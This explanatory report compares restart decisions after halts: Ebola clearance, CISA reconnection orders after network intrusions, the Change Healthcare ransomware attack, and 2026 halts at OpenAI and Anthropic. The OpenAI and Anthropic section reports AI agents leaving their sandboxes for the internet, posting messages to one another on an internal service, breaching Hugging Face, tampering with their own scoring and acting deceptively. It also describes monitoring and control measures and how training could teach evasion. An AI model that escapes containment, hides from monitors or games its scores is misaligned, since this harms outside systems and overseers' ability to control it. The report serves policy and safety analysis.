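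Genetic analysis showed that the two patients' viruses were very similar. Since one patient had come from Congo, a new importation is more likely than undetected spread in Uganda since the summer. The August declaration may therefore have been correct even if she caught the virus in Uganda. The government maintained that the country was still free of Ebola, but it barred travellers who had been to Congo from passing through and ordered citizens returning from there to quarantine for 21 days.

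## Reconnecting computer networks after an intrusion

An intruder in a computer network hides on purpose, unlike the Ebola virus, so a month without signs of trouble is weaker evidence of safety in a network than in an Ebola outbreak. Engineers who reconnect a network therefore try to rebuild its machines from software they trust, instead of waiting to see whether signs appear.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect equipment and set the conditions for reconnecting it. It did this for SolarWinds software in 2020 and Ivanti gateways in 2024. After criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a private company, in 2024, each of its customers decided for itself when to reconnect.

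### SolarWinds: conditions for each network

In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that monitors network equipment. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. CISA's emergency directive *ED 21-01*, first issued on 13 December 2020, required agencies to disconnect or power down the suspect versions immediately. Chief information officers had until noon the next day to attest that their departments had done so.

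Agencies with the necessary skills had to copy the memory of affected machines before disconnecting them. This left the machines connected slightly longer but preserved evidence that switching them off would have destroyed. For the same reason, CISA later said agencies should keep a disconnected machine powered on if they could examine it or were looking for someone who could.

CISA also barred agencies from reconnecting the machines to their main networks until it told them to rebuild. SolarWinds was preparing a patch, but agencies could not use it to reinstall Orion without further guidance. The restriction was sensible because the malicious code had arrived in the company's own updates.

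CISA relaxed the halt in stages. By the end of December it had identified which versions contained the malicious code and let agencies keep running the other versions, provided they updated them, according to CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01 Older Supplemental Guidance* (2020). On 6 January 2021 it set conditions that depended on what had happened in each network.

| Category | What had happened | Condition for running Orion |
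|---|---|---|
| 1 | The network had never run an infected version | Updated software and tighter security settings |
| 2 | An infected version had, at most, signalled to the attackers' server | Forensic investigation, report to CISA, full rebuild and new passwords |
| 3 | The attackers had gone further | No rebuilding or reconnection before consulting CISA, which could add conditions |

To qualify for the middle set of conditions, an agency had to show by forensic analysis that the attackers had done nothing more, and list the methods it used. An agency that could neither analyse its machines nor search them for known signs of the attack had to assume a breach. Without this rule, the agencies with the weakest investigators would have reconnected first because they would have found the least evidence.

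The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, examined the new version of Orion and verified that the malicious code was gone. CISA explained that this check could not cover other flaws in Orion. The attackers probably knew the code well enough to find such flaws, because they had long had access to the process SolarWinds used to build it.

Every agency that ran Orion therefore had to accept the remaining risk, block the Orion servers from the public internet, keep logs for at least 180 days and install later updates within 48 hours. Blocking internet traffic limits the damage from an undetected flaw because an outsider cannot easily send commands to a machine with no route to the internet.

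The networks that the attackers had penetrated furthest took the longest to clear. In April 2021 CISA ordered agencies to finish removing the intruders from these networks by 16 July, seven months after the first order, or within 90 days of any later discovery. An agency that could not meet the deadline had to submit a dated plan for the remaining work.

Under CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, the agencies had to carry out the steps in a fixed order and then check that they had removed the intruder. The order matters because an intruder who still controls a machine can steal a new password as easily as the old one.

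The directive had no expiry date, so it stayed in force by default. CISA formally closed it in January 2026 after judging that it had achieved its objectives and that its requirements were out of date, according to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*. By then agencies had been able to run Orion again for about five years.

### Ivanti: disconnect everything, then rebuild

Ivanti's Connect Secure gateways let staff reach an organisation's network from outside. After attackers began exploiting flaws in them and in a related product, Policy Secure, CISA first responded with *ED 24-01* (2024). The directive, issued on 19 January, gave agencies three days to install a temporary fix. They then had to run Ivanti's integrity checker, which looks for signs of tampering, and remove a device only if it found any.

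CISA abandoned this approach twelve days later. Attackers had found ways round the fix, and some had removed traces of their intrusion, which limited what the checker could detect. CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1*, issued on 31 January, required every gateway to be disconnected by 11:59 p.m. on 2 February, whether or not anyone had found an intruder, and set out the steps for bringing a gateway back.

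| Step | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Export the settings | Saves the configuration for later use |
| Reset the device to its factory state | Removes malware and changes left on the device |
| Rebuild it and upgrade the software | Closes the known flaws, so the attackers cannot return the same way |
| Re-import the settings | Restores the gateway's normal functions |
| Revoke and reissue certificates, keys and passwords | Makes stolen copies useless |

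Agencies also had to assume that attackers had compromised the network accounts linked to the gateways. They had to reset passwords twice for accounts on their own servers, because a network can keep accepting an old password for a while after a single change. They had to cancel the digital tickets and tokens that keep users logged in, because an intruder could keep using them without a password.

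The agencies had until 1 March to deal with these accounts, but could reconnect a gateway as soon as they had completed the steps in the table. An intruder could therefore still have a working account on the network behind a gateway for almost four weeks after it returned to service. Agencies reported their progress on 5 February and 1 March, but did not need CISA's approval to reconnect a device.

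A week after the disconnection deadline, CISA changed the conditions because Ivanti had disclosed another flaw on 8 February, when some agencies had already returned their gateways to service. *Supplemental Direction V2* gave those agencies until 12 February to install a new update and required them to install later fixes within 48 hours of release.

CISA also warned that a sophisticated attacker might leave malware that survived a factory reset and lay dormant indefinitely. Even so, it let agencies reconnect more gateways by following the same steps. The reset would still remove simpler malware, but after this warning a completed checklist was no longer strong evidence that a device was clean. An agency that wanted to avoid the risk could leave its gateways disconnected permanently.

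### Rebuilding or searching

Investigators who search a network must find everything the intruder left behind, whereas rebuilding the network also erases what they have not found. Suppose an intruder has made ten hidden changes and investigators have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Their chance of finding all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance of finding each change, they would miss something in about one network in ten. Real searches can do worse, because skilled intruders hide things where the usual tools do not check.

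Rebuilding depends on having a clean copy. A backup may contain the malware if an organisation made it after the intrusion, so CISA told agencies to label and isolate backups of the infected Orion versions. SolarWinds customers had a further problem because the vendor's official software was infected too. An older backup may be clean, but it restores old flaws and loses recent work.

Rebuilding machines doesn't cancel stolen passwords or close an entry point that nobody has found. CISA had evidence that the SolarWinds attackers had also entered networks by routes unrelated to Orion. An agency that rebuilt only its Orion servers could have left those routes open, so investigators still have to search for stolen passwords and other entry points even when engineers plan to replace every suspect machine.

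CISA's *ED 25-03*, issued in September 2025, required agencies to check their Cisco firewalls for intruders, disconnect any firewalls that Cisco no longer supported and upgrade the rest. The repair was incomplete at one agency, The Record's *CISA* (2026) reported. Hackers had planted a program called FIRESTARTER on its firewall before the upgrade, and in March 2026 they returned without using the original flaws again. They also used accounts that were no longer active at the agency.

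The upgrade had left the implant in place because the implant sat in the operating system underneath the firewall software (Cisco, 2026). Cisco published a command for finding the implant's process, but said that the attackers could rename the process and that a legitimate process sometimes gave the same result. An administrator could therefore miss an infected firewall or suspect a clean one.

CISA updated its orders in April 2026. Agencies had to finish checks and updates by 24 April and hard-reset the firewalls by 30 April, according to SecurityWeek (2026). The hard reset meant unplugging the device, because an ordinary restart would not remove the implant. But CISA told organisations not to unplug a device until directed to, probably because doing so would erase the evidence in its memory.

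Cisco recommended wiping the device and reinstalling its software instead of cutting its power, which could corrupt the disk. It told customers with a confirmed intrusion to distrust every setting, reconfigure the device and generate new keys. The Ivanti procedure had let agencies re-import their old settings, which is faster but could restore the intruder's changes. Cisco's advice is safer if the administrator has a reliable record of what the settings should be.

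CISA still uses searches to decide which machines need rebuilding. *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that in February 2026 it ordered agencies to rebuild another type of Cisco system, used to manage large networks, if they found that an attacker had gained root access, or full control of the machine. This spares agencies from rebuilding clean systems, but it works only if the attacker leaves evidence. After the Ivanti and Cisco cases, rebuilding exposed devices by default would be safer when attackers are known to erase their tracks. Agencies could then use the search to learn where else the attackers went.

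### Change Healthcare: every customer decides

Change Healthcare, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group, carries claims and payments between US medical providers, pharmacies and insurers. It processes 15 billion transactions a year, according to Pallone (2024), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery of Ranking Member Frank Pallone, Jr*. On 21 February 2024 the criminal group ALPHV attacked it with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, acknowledged to Congress that multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, had been missing (Fox, *UHG says it's rebuilding Change Healthcare with cloud-based security*).

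UnitedHealth cut off Change's systems and rebuilt its infrastructure from scratch. It restored pharmacy services first, which made sense because patients could not wait weeks for medicine. The dates in the table below come from the timetable UnitedHealth announced on 7 March. The status on 1 May comes from Witty's evidence, as reported by Government Technology's *CEO* and Healthcare Finance News.

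| Service | Start of restoration in 2024 | Position on 1 May |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy claims | Available by 7 March | Nearly all pharmacies could process claims |
| Payments | Connections from 15 March | About 86% of the earlier level |
| Medical claims | Testing and reconnection from 18 March | Near normal, partly because providers had switched to other routes |
| Oldest claims systems | After the newer ones | Not fully restored |

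A hospital could use a restored service only after both the hospital and its insurers had reconnected. Soon after the attack, the American Hospital Association advised exposed organisations to consider disconnecting from Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes Change, until someone independent judged it safe to reconnect. UnitedHealth therefore had to prove that reconnecting was safe, but there was no common standard of proof, so one hospital could accept the company's word while another waited for an outside expert's report.

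When members decide separately whether to reconnect, a network can stay mostly idle even after many have returned. Suppose that hospitals sending 60 per cent of claims and insurers receiving 60 per cent have reconnected, and that every hospital splits its claims among insurers in the same proportions. Only 36 per cent of claims (0.6 × 0.6) can then get from hospital to insurer. If both shares rise to 80 per cent, the share of claims that can get through rises only to 64 per cent.

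Each organisation also has a reason to let others go first. The first hospital to reconnect takes the risk that malware remains, while the others can watch what happens without taking that risk themselves. If they all wait, the service stays idle although nobody has decided that it should. The others also learn little by watching, since an intruder can stay quiet until more valuable targets have connected.

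An outside attestation can reduce the delay. In March 2024 UnitedHealth said it expected to have third-party attestations available before its medical claims services went live. A single examination by a security firm can replace hundreds of separate ones, and it gives small medical practices evidence they could not gather themselves. It is also more reliable than a company's own report. In November 2025 CISA found that some Cisco devices that agencies had marked as "patched" still ran vulnerable software, according to *ED 25-03 Guidance for Device Updates and Patching November 12, 2025*, which TripleHelix (2025) reposted on a security forum.

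An attestation covers only what the examiner checked, on the day of the check. A payment server may contain no known malware while the attackers still hold working passwords or can enter through another system. The company being examined usually pays the examiner, and a mistake in a shared report could lead every customer to reconnect at once. A useful report would therefore state which machines engineers had rebuilt, where the clean software came from, how the intruders had entered, and whether the company had replaced every password and key they could have copied.

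The customers' freedom to refuse has some advantages over an order from a regulator. Like the New York trading firms in 2001, a hospital is harmed by either a long closure or a failed reopening. It can also move to a competitor, which puts pressure on the company to produce good evidence. This freedom is much less useful to customers who can neither judge the evidence nor tolerate a delay.

In April 2024 UnitedHealth expected the attack to cost it as much as $1.6 billion that year, according to BenefitsPRO's *UnitedHealth CEO to testify before Congress about cyberattack* (2024), and it later put the figure at about $3.1 billion. Medical providers also lost money while their payments were late. Healthcare Finance News reported that Representative Kim Schrier told Witty about a physical therapy firm in her district whose owners had mortgaged their house to pay their staff. Witty said that providers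 who depended on the oldest systems could keep getting interest-free support while they waited.

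## How OpenAI and Anthropic restarted halted AI work in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic halted some training and testing of their AI models in July 2026, and OpenAI halted more in September. Engineers rebuilding a network after an ordinary intrusion try to keep the intruder out, but here the intruders were the companies' own models, which both companies wanted to go on training and testing. Each company wrote its own restart conditions and decided for itself when it had met them.

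The halts mainly affected reinforcement learning (RL) and cybersecurity evaluations. In RL, a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to score higher. In cybersecurity evaluations, the developer tests how well a model can attack software. Both often involve agents, which are copies of a model that can run programs and take many steps without a person directing them.

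| Developer | Work halted | Halt in 2026 | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity evaluations | Early July | By 8 July |
| OpenAI | Jobs in research clusters that ran code or used online tools | After the July breach | Job by job; some still halted on 26 August |
| OpenAI | RL on the latest models intended for release | Disclosed on 18 August | After two weeks |
| OpenAI | Largest planned RL run | On hold by 18 August | 28 August |
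| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 20 September | 1 October |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity evaluations | 23 July | By 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | After the July incidents | Most RL by 31 August; some environments still closed |

### A restart that failed within days

OpenAI reported in August that, from May, its agents in training had found unauthorised ways to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. On 4 July their activity brought the service down. The security team closed a route it knew about, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the company restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. Agents had regained internet access by 8 July, and by 11 July they had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not connect its models with that breach until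 20 July.

The security team had repaired the service without understanding what the agents had been doing on it. Another team had noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. A clean service was also a poor condition for restarting, because much of the hazard lay in the model, which the rebuild did not change. An intruder shut out of a rebuilt network has to find a way back in, but OpenAI itself put the same model back to work beside the rebuilt service.

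### Reopening job by job

After the breach, OpenAI imposed a much wider halt. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then decided job by job which could resume. Jobs that ran model-written code now needed a stronger sandbox (an isolated computing environment). OpenAI also redesigned its network controls so that a break-in at one point should not by itself give access to the internet.

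A second concern arose on 7 August, when OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that this internal policy committed the company to pause development at that level while it worked out further safeguards. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI told the US government that it would delay the model's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Jobs involving Astra had to meet the strictest security standard, and many were still waiting on 18 August.

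OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During that time, it extended its monitoring and red-teamed its own research environments, attacking them to find weaknesses. Fortune described the pause as the first time the company had paused any development over safety.

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while it ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. The large run was still on hold on 26 August, and OpenAI restarted it two days later, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI had not said in either of its August posts what results it needed from the smaller runs, so readers could not tell how close the large run was to restarting. Small runs are a sensible first phase because a fault in one is likely to do less damage. But they are weaker evidence about a larger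 run, in which a model may acquire abilities that models in the smaller runs never had.

Safety and alignment jobs moved into the new environments first. (Alignment research tries to make models behave as their developers intend.) Moving them first helps because they can produce the evidence needed to judge all the others. Safety jobs can still be dangerous, as with the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards to find out what protection its models would need. The order is reasonable because even the first jobs had to meet the new security standard.

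### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in RL or evaluations. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass possible problems to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

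This rule is a re-closure trigger and places the burden of proof on those who want to keep going. An engineer woken at 3 a.m. who can't tell whether an alarm is real should stop the run. If the alert and the investigation each take the full half hour, the pause comes an hour after detection.

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity of July's Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring in place, and the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how the monitors would handle unfamiliar behaviour, since OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to improve how well they spot this kind of activity. The company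 had relied on a similar test when it redeployed an internal model earlier in the summer. It replayed a small set of cases in which that model had misbehaved, and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only ones it judged minor.

Monitoring a model takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running it. A company that monitored everything it ran, with a fixed amount of computing power, could therefore do 1/1.2, or about 83 per cent, of the work it did before. OpenAI says this share varies substantially between jobs.

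### The September halt and the October terms

On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It reached an outside chatbot, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI noticed this isolation failure much faster than the one in July, when 11 days passed between the agents regaining internet access and the security alert that exposed them.

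Press reports differ on when OpenAI's pause began. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* gives 20 September, while NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September. 20 September is almost certainly right, because The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that it restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, known as frontier models, not just the run that had gone wrong. It described the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The main new condition was that frontier models would train without any access to the live internet. Agents practise browsing on stored copies of web pages instead. They can still use browsers and run code inside the closed environment, but may communicate only with agents that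 OpenAI has authorised, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

If a half-trained model is cut off from the internet, OpenAI has to show only that the model can't get online, not that it would behave well there. After July, OpenAI removed many outside connections but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. It then had teams of its strongest models attack the system, using a large amount of computing power, and they found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service. OpenAI says it repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and informed the suppliers.

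OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a difficult route, and the agents had shown in July that they could find such routes.

A long list of repaired flaws could mean that few are left, or that the system had many to begin with. Engineers can estimate how many remain by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with ten in common. The second team has found half of the flaws the first team found. If it also found half of all the flaws, there were 30 in total. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate depends on the teams searching independently. Agents built on the same model will tend to find and miss the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low.

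### Safety cases before training continues

Three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more formal requirement, that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, like those European airlines prepare before flying through volcanic ash.

The guidelines cover three lines of defence, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*:

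- alignment: remove training tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test, and block training if measures of the model's awareness of being tested pass a set threshold;
- containment: red-team the sandboxes, the network and every service the model could touch, using copies saved partway through the training run;
- monitoring: watch agents live, keep records that nobody can alter, alert a person on call, and pause a run automatically before it causes harm.

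A developer can't finish the safety case before a training run begins, because the barrier is tested by copies of the model saved during training. Those copies don't exist until training produces them, and the model keeps changing afterwards. The developer therefore has to renew the safety case as the model improves, which is presumably why OpenAI wrote of *continuing* a run as well as starting one. An airline's safety case is simpler to maintain because its engines do not become more capable between flights.

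These guidelines were a proposal, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn them into fixed practice. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines also cover only RL training, although the July breach happened during evaluations. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi doubted that the guidelines would be enough but thought that full adoption would be a very large improvement. By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases.

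### Anthropic's halts

After OpenAI disclosed its breach, Anthropic began on 23 July to review transcripts of its past evaluations for similar problems. Anthropic reported that it found some in which its model Claude might have accessed the internet, and that it stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. The review found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been told that an outside company's test environment was offline, but it had been left connected to the internet by mistake.

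The internal evaluations resumed after a brief pause. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company had by that date moved its high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes and built a classifier, a program that recognises attempts to probe or leave the test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's 30-minute rule instead lets the activity continue while people investigate. Anthropic's approach is safer if the classifier is accurate, but false alarms will end harmless tests.

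Outside evaluators could resume once they adopted a set of practices. They had to check before every evaluation that the sandbox was closed, and have the model try to escape from it under close supervision. They also had to state what the model may not touch, monitor it throughout, and confirm that each task had a solution. This last check matters because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. OpenAI's figures support this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach, and those 198 tasks, 22 per cent of the total, made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

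Anthropic also limited internet access, but less completely than OpenAI later did. Its cybersecurity evaluations run offline by default. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted scope. This sets a condition for opening a connection, though Anthropic does not quantify "reliably".

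Anthropic paused the higher-risk RL environments (sets of tasks and the software that scores them) for unreleased models. The halt lasted several weeks and ended in stages. By 31 August most RL had resumed. Some environments remained closed until a person had reviewed them, and others until Anthropic had an improved classifier. Anthropic had to adapt the classifier for training because RL strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. If being caught lowers the score, a model may learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the forbidden act.

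Anthropic had some experience of reopening environments one by one. In April it had frozen all changes to them for about a month, after finding more faults than its reviewers could handle. It flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Each repaired environment needed a new certificate before another training run could use it. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is vulnerable to the same mistake, because a run continues if staff wrongly conclude that an alert is false.

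An experiment supports the decision to inspect each environment. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating or could have rewarded it. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before that training, and several public Claude models, misbehaved less. This is good evidence that flawed environments can cause such behaviour, but it doesn't show how much they contributed to the real incidents, because ordinary training contains a much smaller share of flawed tasks.

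Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added evaluations aimed directly at the behaviour, but says the most worrying behaviour remains difficult to identify before release. A model that passes these tests could therefore still cause trouble after a restart.

### The developers as judges of their own restarts

OpenAI announced its September pause within days but did not disclose the restart until training had been running again for three weeks, so outsiders could not question the decision to restart during that time. The delay may have given suppliers time to fix flaws in their software before OpenAI described them, but the company could have announced the restart without describing the flaws.

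METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that evaluate AI safety, had examined OpenAI's monitoring too early to judge the October terms. Each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July and found several new weaknesses. On 22 October they reported that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which the company could remove sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

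Anthropic also restarted its evaluations before any independent verdict. On 31 August, when they were running again, the company was still planning a review with METR.

There is a good case for leaving these decisions to the developers. Their engineers know the systems and can act at once. Anthropic, for example, stopped its evaluations the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring while METR and Redwood examined it, so an outside certificate could be out of date before anyone read it. AI companies also worry that evaluators might reveal secrets to competitors, and a public list of unfixed weaknesses would help attackers.

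These points justify letting a developer halt work without permission and design its own repairs, but they are weaker reasons for letting it alone decide whether the repairs are good enough. Two researchers found new weaknesses in three weeks, so outsiders can learn the systems quickly if the company cooperates. Outsiders could check the repairs privately before a restart and publish only their conclusion.

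The stronger objection is that OpenAI loses time and money on every day of a halt, while much of the harm from a bad restart falls on others. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, The Straits Times reported. A developer can also withdraw its own rules. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios. This is one argument for the bills that the incidents prompted.

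OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that internal checks can stop a valuable project. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as normal business, since users would not have liked the model. A company has more commercial reason to withhold a product that would annoy its customers than to prolong a training halt that they never notice.

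OpenAI's terms are least clear about internet access. It will train frontier models offline until improved safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget noted that the company did not say what those improvements would be. Training was still offline on 18 November, when OpenAI described its current process. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The members of these bodies are not the people running the training, but they belong to the same organisation.

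Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI has since proposed requiring all developers to show adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, and that a shared rule would prevent this. It wants the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model, but has not decided the level at which the check would apply or what a developer would have to show to pass.

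## What proposed AI shutdown laws say about lifting an order

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to restart the work they had halted in 2026. Two American proposals, neither of which is law, would let government officials order an AI system to stop, and would therefore make those officials responsible for deciding when it may run again. A bill in Congress contains no rule for lifting such an order. Recommendations that California's government published in November would require officials to withdraw the order once the imminent danger has passed, but it is unclear who would have to show that it has.

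### The federal bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, give emergency orders to an AI company. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

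- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment, by the system, of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

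The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The Secretary could tell a company to suspend certain accounts, cut off all users, stop running the model or shut it down. The list is not exhaustive, so the Secretary could probably also order a company to slow a system down.

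The bill sets no maximum duration for an order, no condition for restarting and no date for reviewing whether the order is still needed. An order would therefore stay in force until the Secretary withdrew it or a court struck it down.

The condition that triggers an order cannot also determine when the order ends, because it concerns a past event. If a system caused $100 million of damage in March, that is still true in June, even if engineers have since removed the fault. A developer could argue that a full shutdown was no longer proportionate once the danger had decreased. However, the bill requires the Secretary to choose a proportionate measure when making the order, and does not require the Secretary to reassess it later.

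A company has 48 hours after an order to petition the Secretary to reconsider it, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, and the petition fails if the Secretary does nothing, so the process ends within seven days of the order. Two days may be long enough to show that the Secretary has blamed the wrong system, but hardly long enough to repair one. OpenAI's September halt, for example, lasted 11 days. A company that finished its repairs in the third week could still write to the Secretary, but the bill doesn't require a reply.

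The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Federal courts usually judge an agency's order on the evidence the agency had when it acted. A judge could therefore end a halt that was unjustified from the start, but would probably give little weight to repairs the company made afterward.

The bill also sets no standard of proof. The Secretary must "determine" that an incident has occurred, and the halt then continues by default, so in practice the company bears the burden of proof. That default is reasonable for a system that has hidden its actions from its monitors, but harsh if the Secretary was mistaken and the company could not prove it within two days.

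### Gathering evidence during a federal halt

Some parts of the bill would help a company make its case for restarting a model. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour, and the records of its activity. Investigators need both to find out what went wrong.

Safety tests may require running the model, and an order to "stop inference", which means to stop running the trained model, would bar those tests if the company took it literally. The Secretary could exempt tests in an isolated environment, but the bill does not mention such an exemption. It excludes red-teaming and other structured testing from the definition of an incident, but that exclusion does not address what a company may do during a halt.

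After the company confirms that it has obeyed the order, the Secretary must verify this through an audit, an inspection or a similar check. The bill does not require a similar check of repairs. The Secretary must also report to Congress on the incident and the measures ordered, but not on the reasons for lifting them. CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but the bill does not require any for restarting them.

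The bill also directs the Secretary to consider a graduated framework of measures, including throttling a system, disabling one of its capabilities and moving its users to an earlier version. The bill does not require a phased reopening, but officials could create one by applying these measures in reverse. For example, they could let a company restore a slower service, or one without the capability that caused the trouble, before allowing full use.

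A company that restarted without permission would risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its systems ($500 million / 365), so the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times that. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year would take in more each day than the maximum fine. For the largest developers, the stronger deterrent is probably the Secretary's power to refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the halt.

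The exclusion for testing could end an order whether or not the model is safe to run. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), a release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, presents the bill partly as a response to the Hugging Face breach, which began during an evaluation. OpenAI could have argued that the breach was part of structured testing and so gave the Secretary no power to act. The Secretary could reply that an attack on another company's servers is not part of any test, and the bill's definition of red-teaming does require a controlled environment. The Secretary has the better argument, but a court that disagreed would lift the order.

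Lieu's office also says that the Department of Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This is a good argument for a law written specifically for AI shutdowns. Congress could not write restart conditions in advance for every incident, because restarting a model that hides its abilities would require different evidence from restarting one that has damaged a power grid. But it could require the Secretary to state the conditions in each order.

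### California's end condition

California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI laws in September 2026 and asked for advice on a kill switch by 16 November. In 2024 he had vetoed an earlier kill switch bill, SB 1047, which would have required some developers to maintain the ability to shut their models down completely, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four outside experts and the California Office of Emergency Services.

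The report proposes that companies prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system itself (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

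UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, gives the most detail on how a shutdown would begin and end. To order one, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the system. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed.

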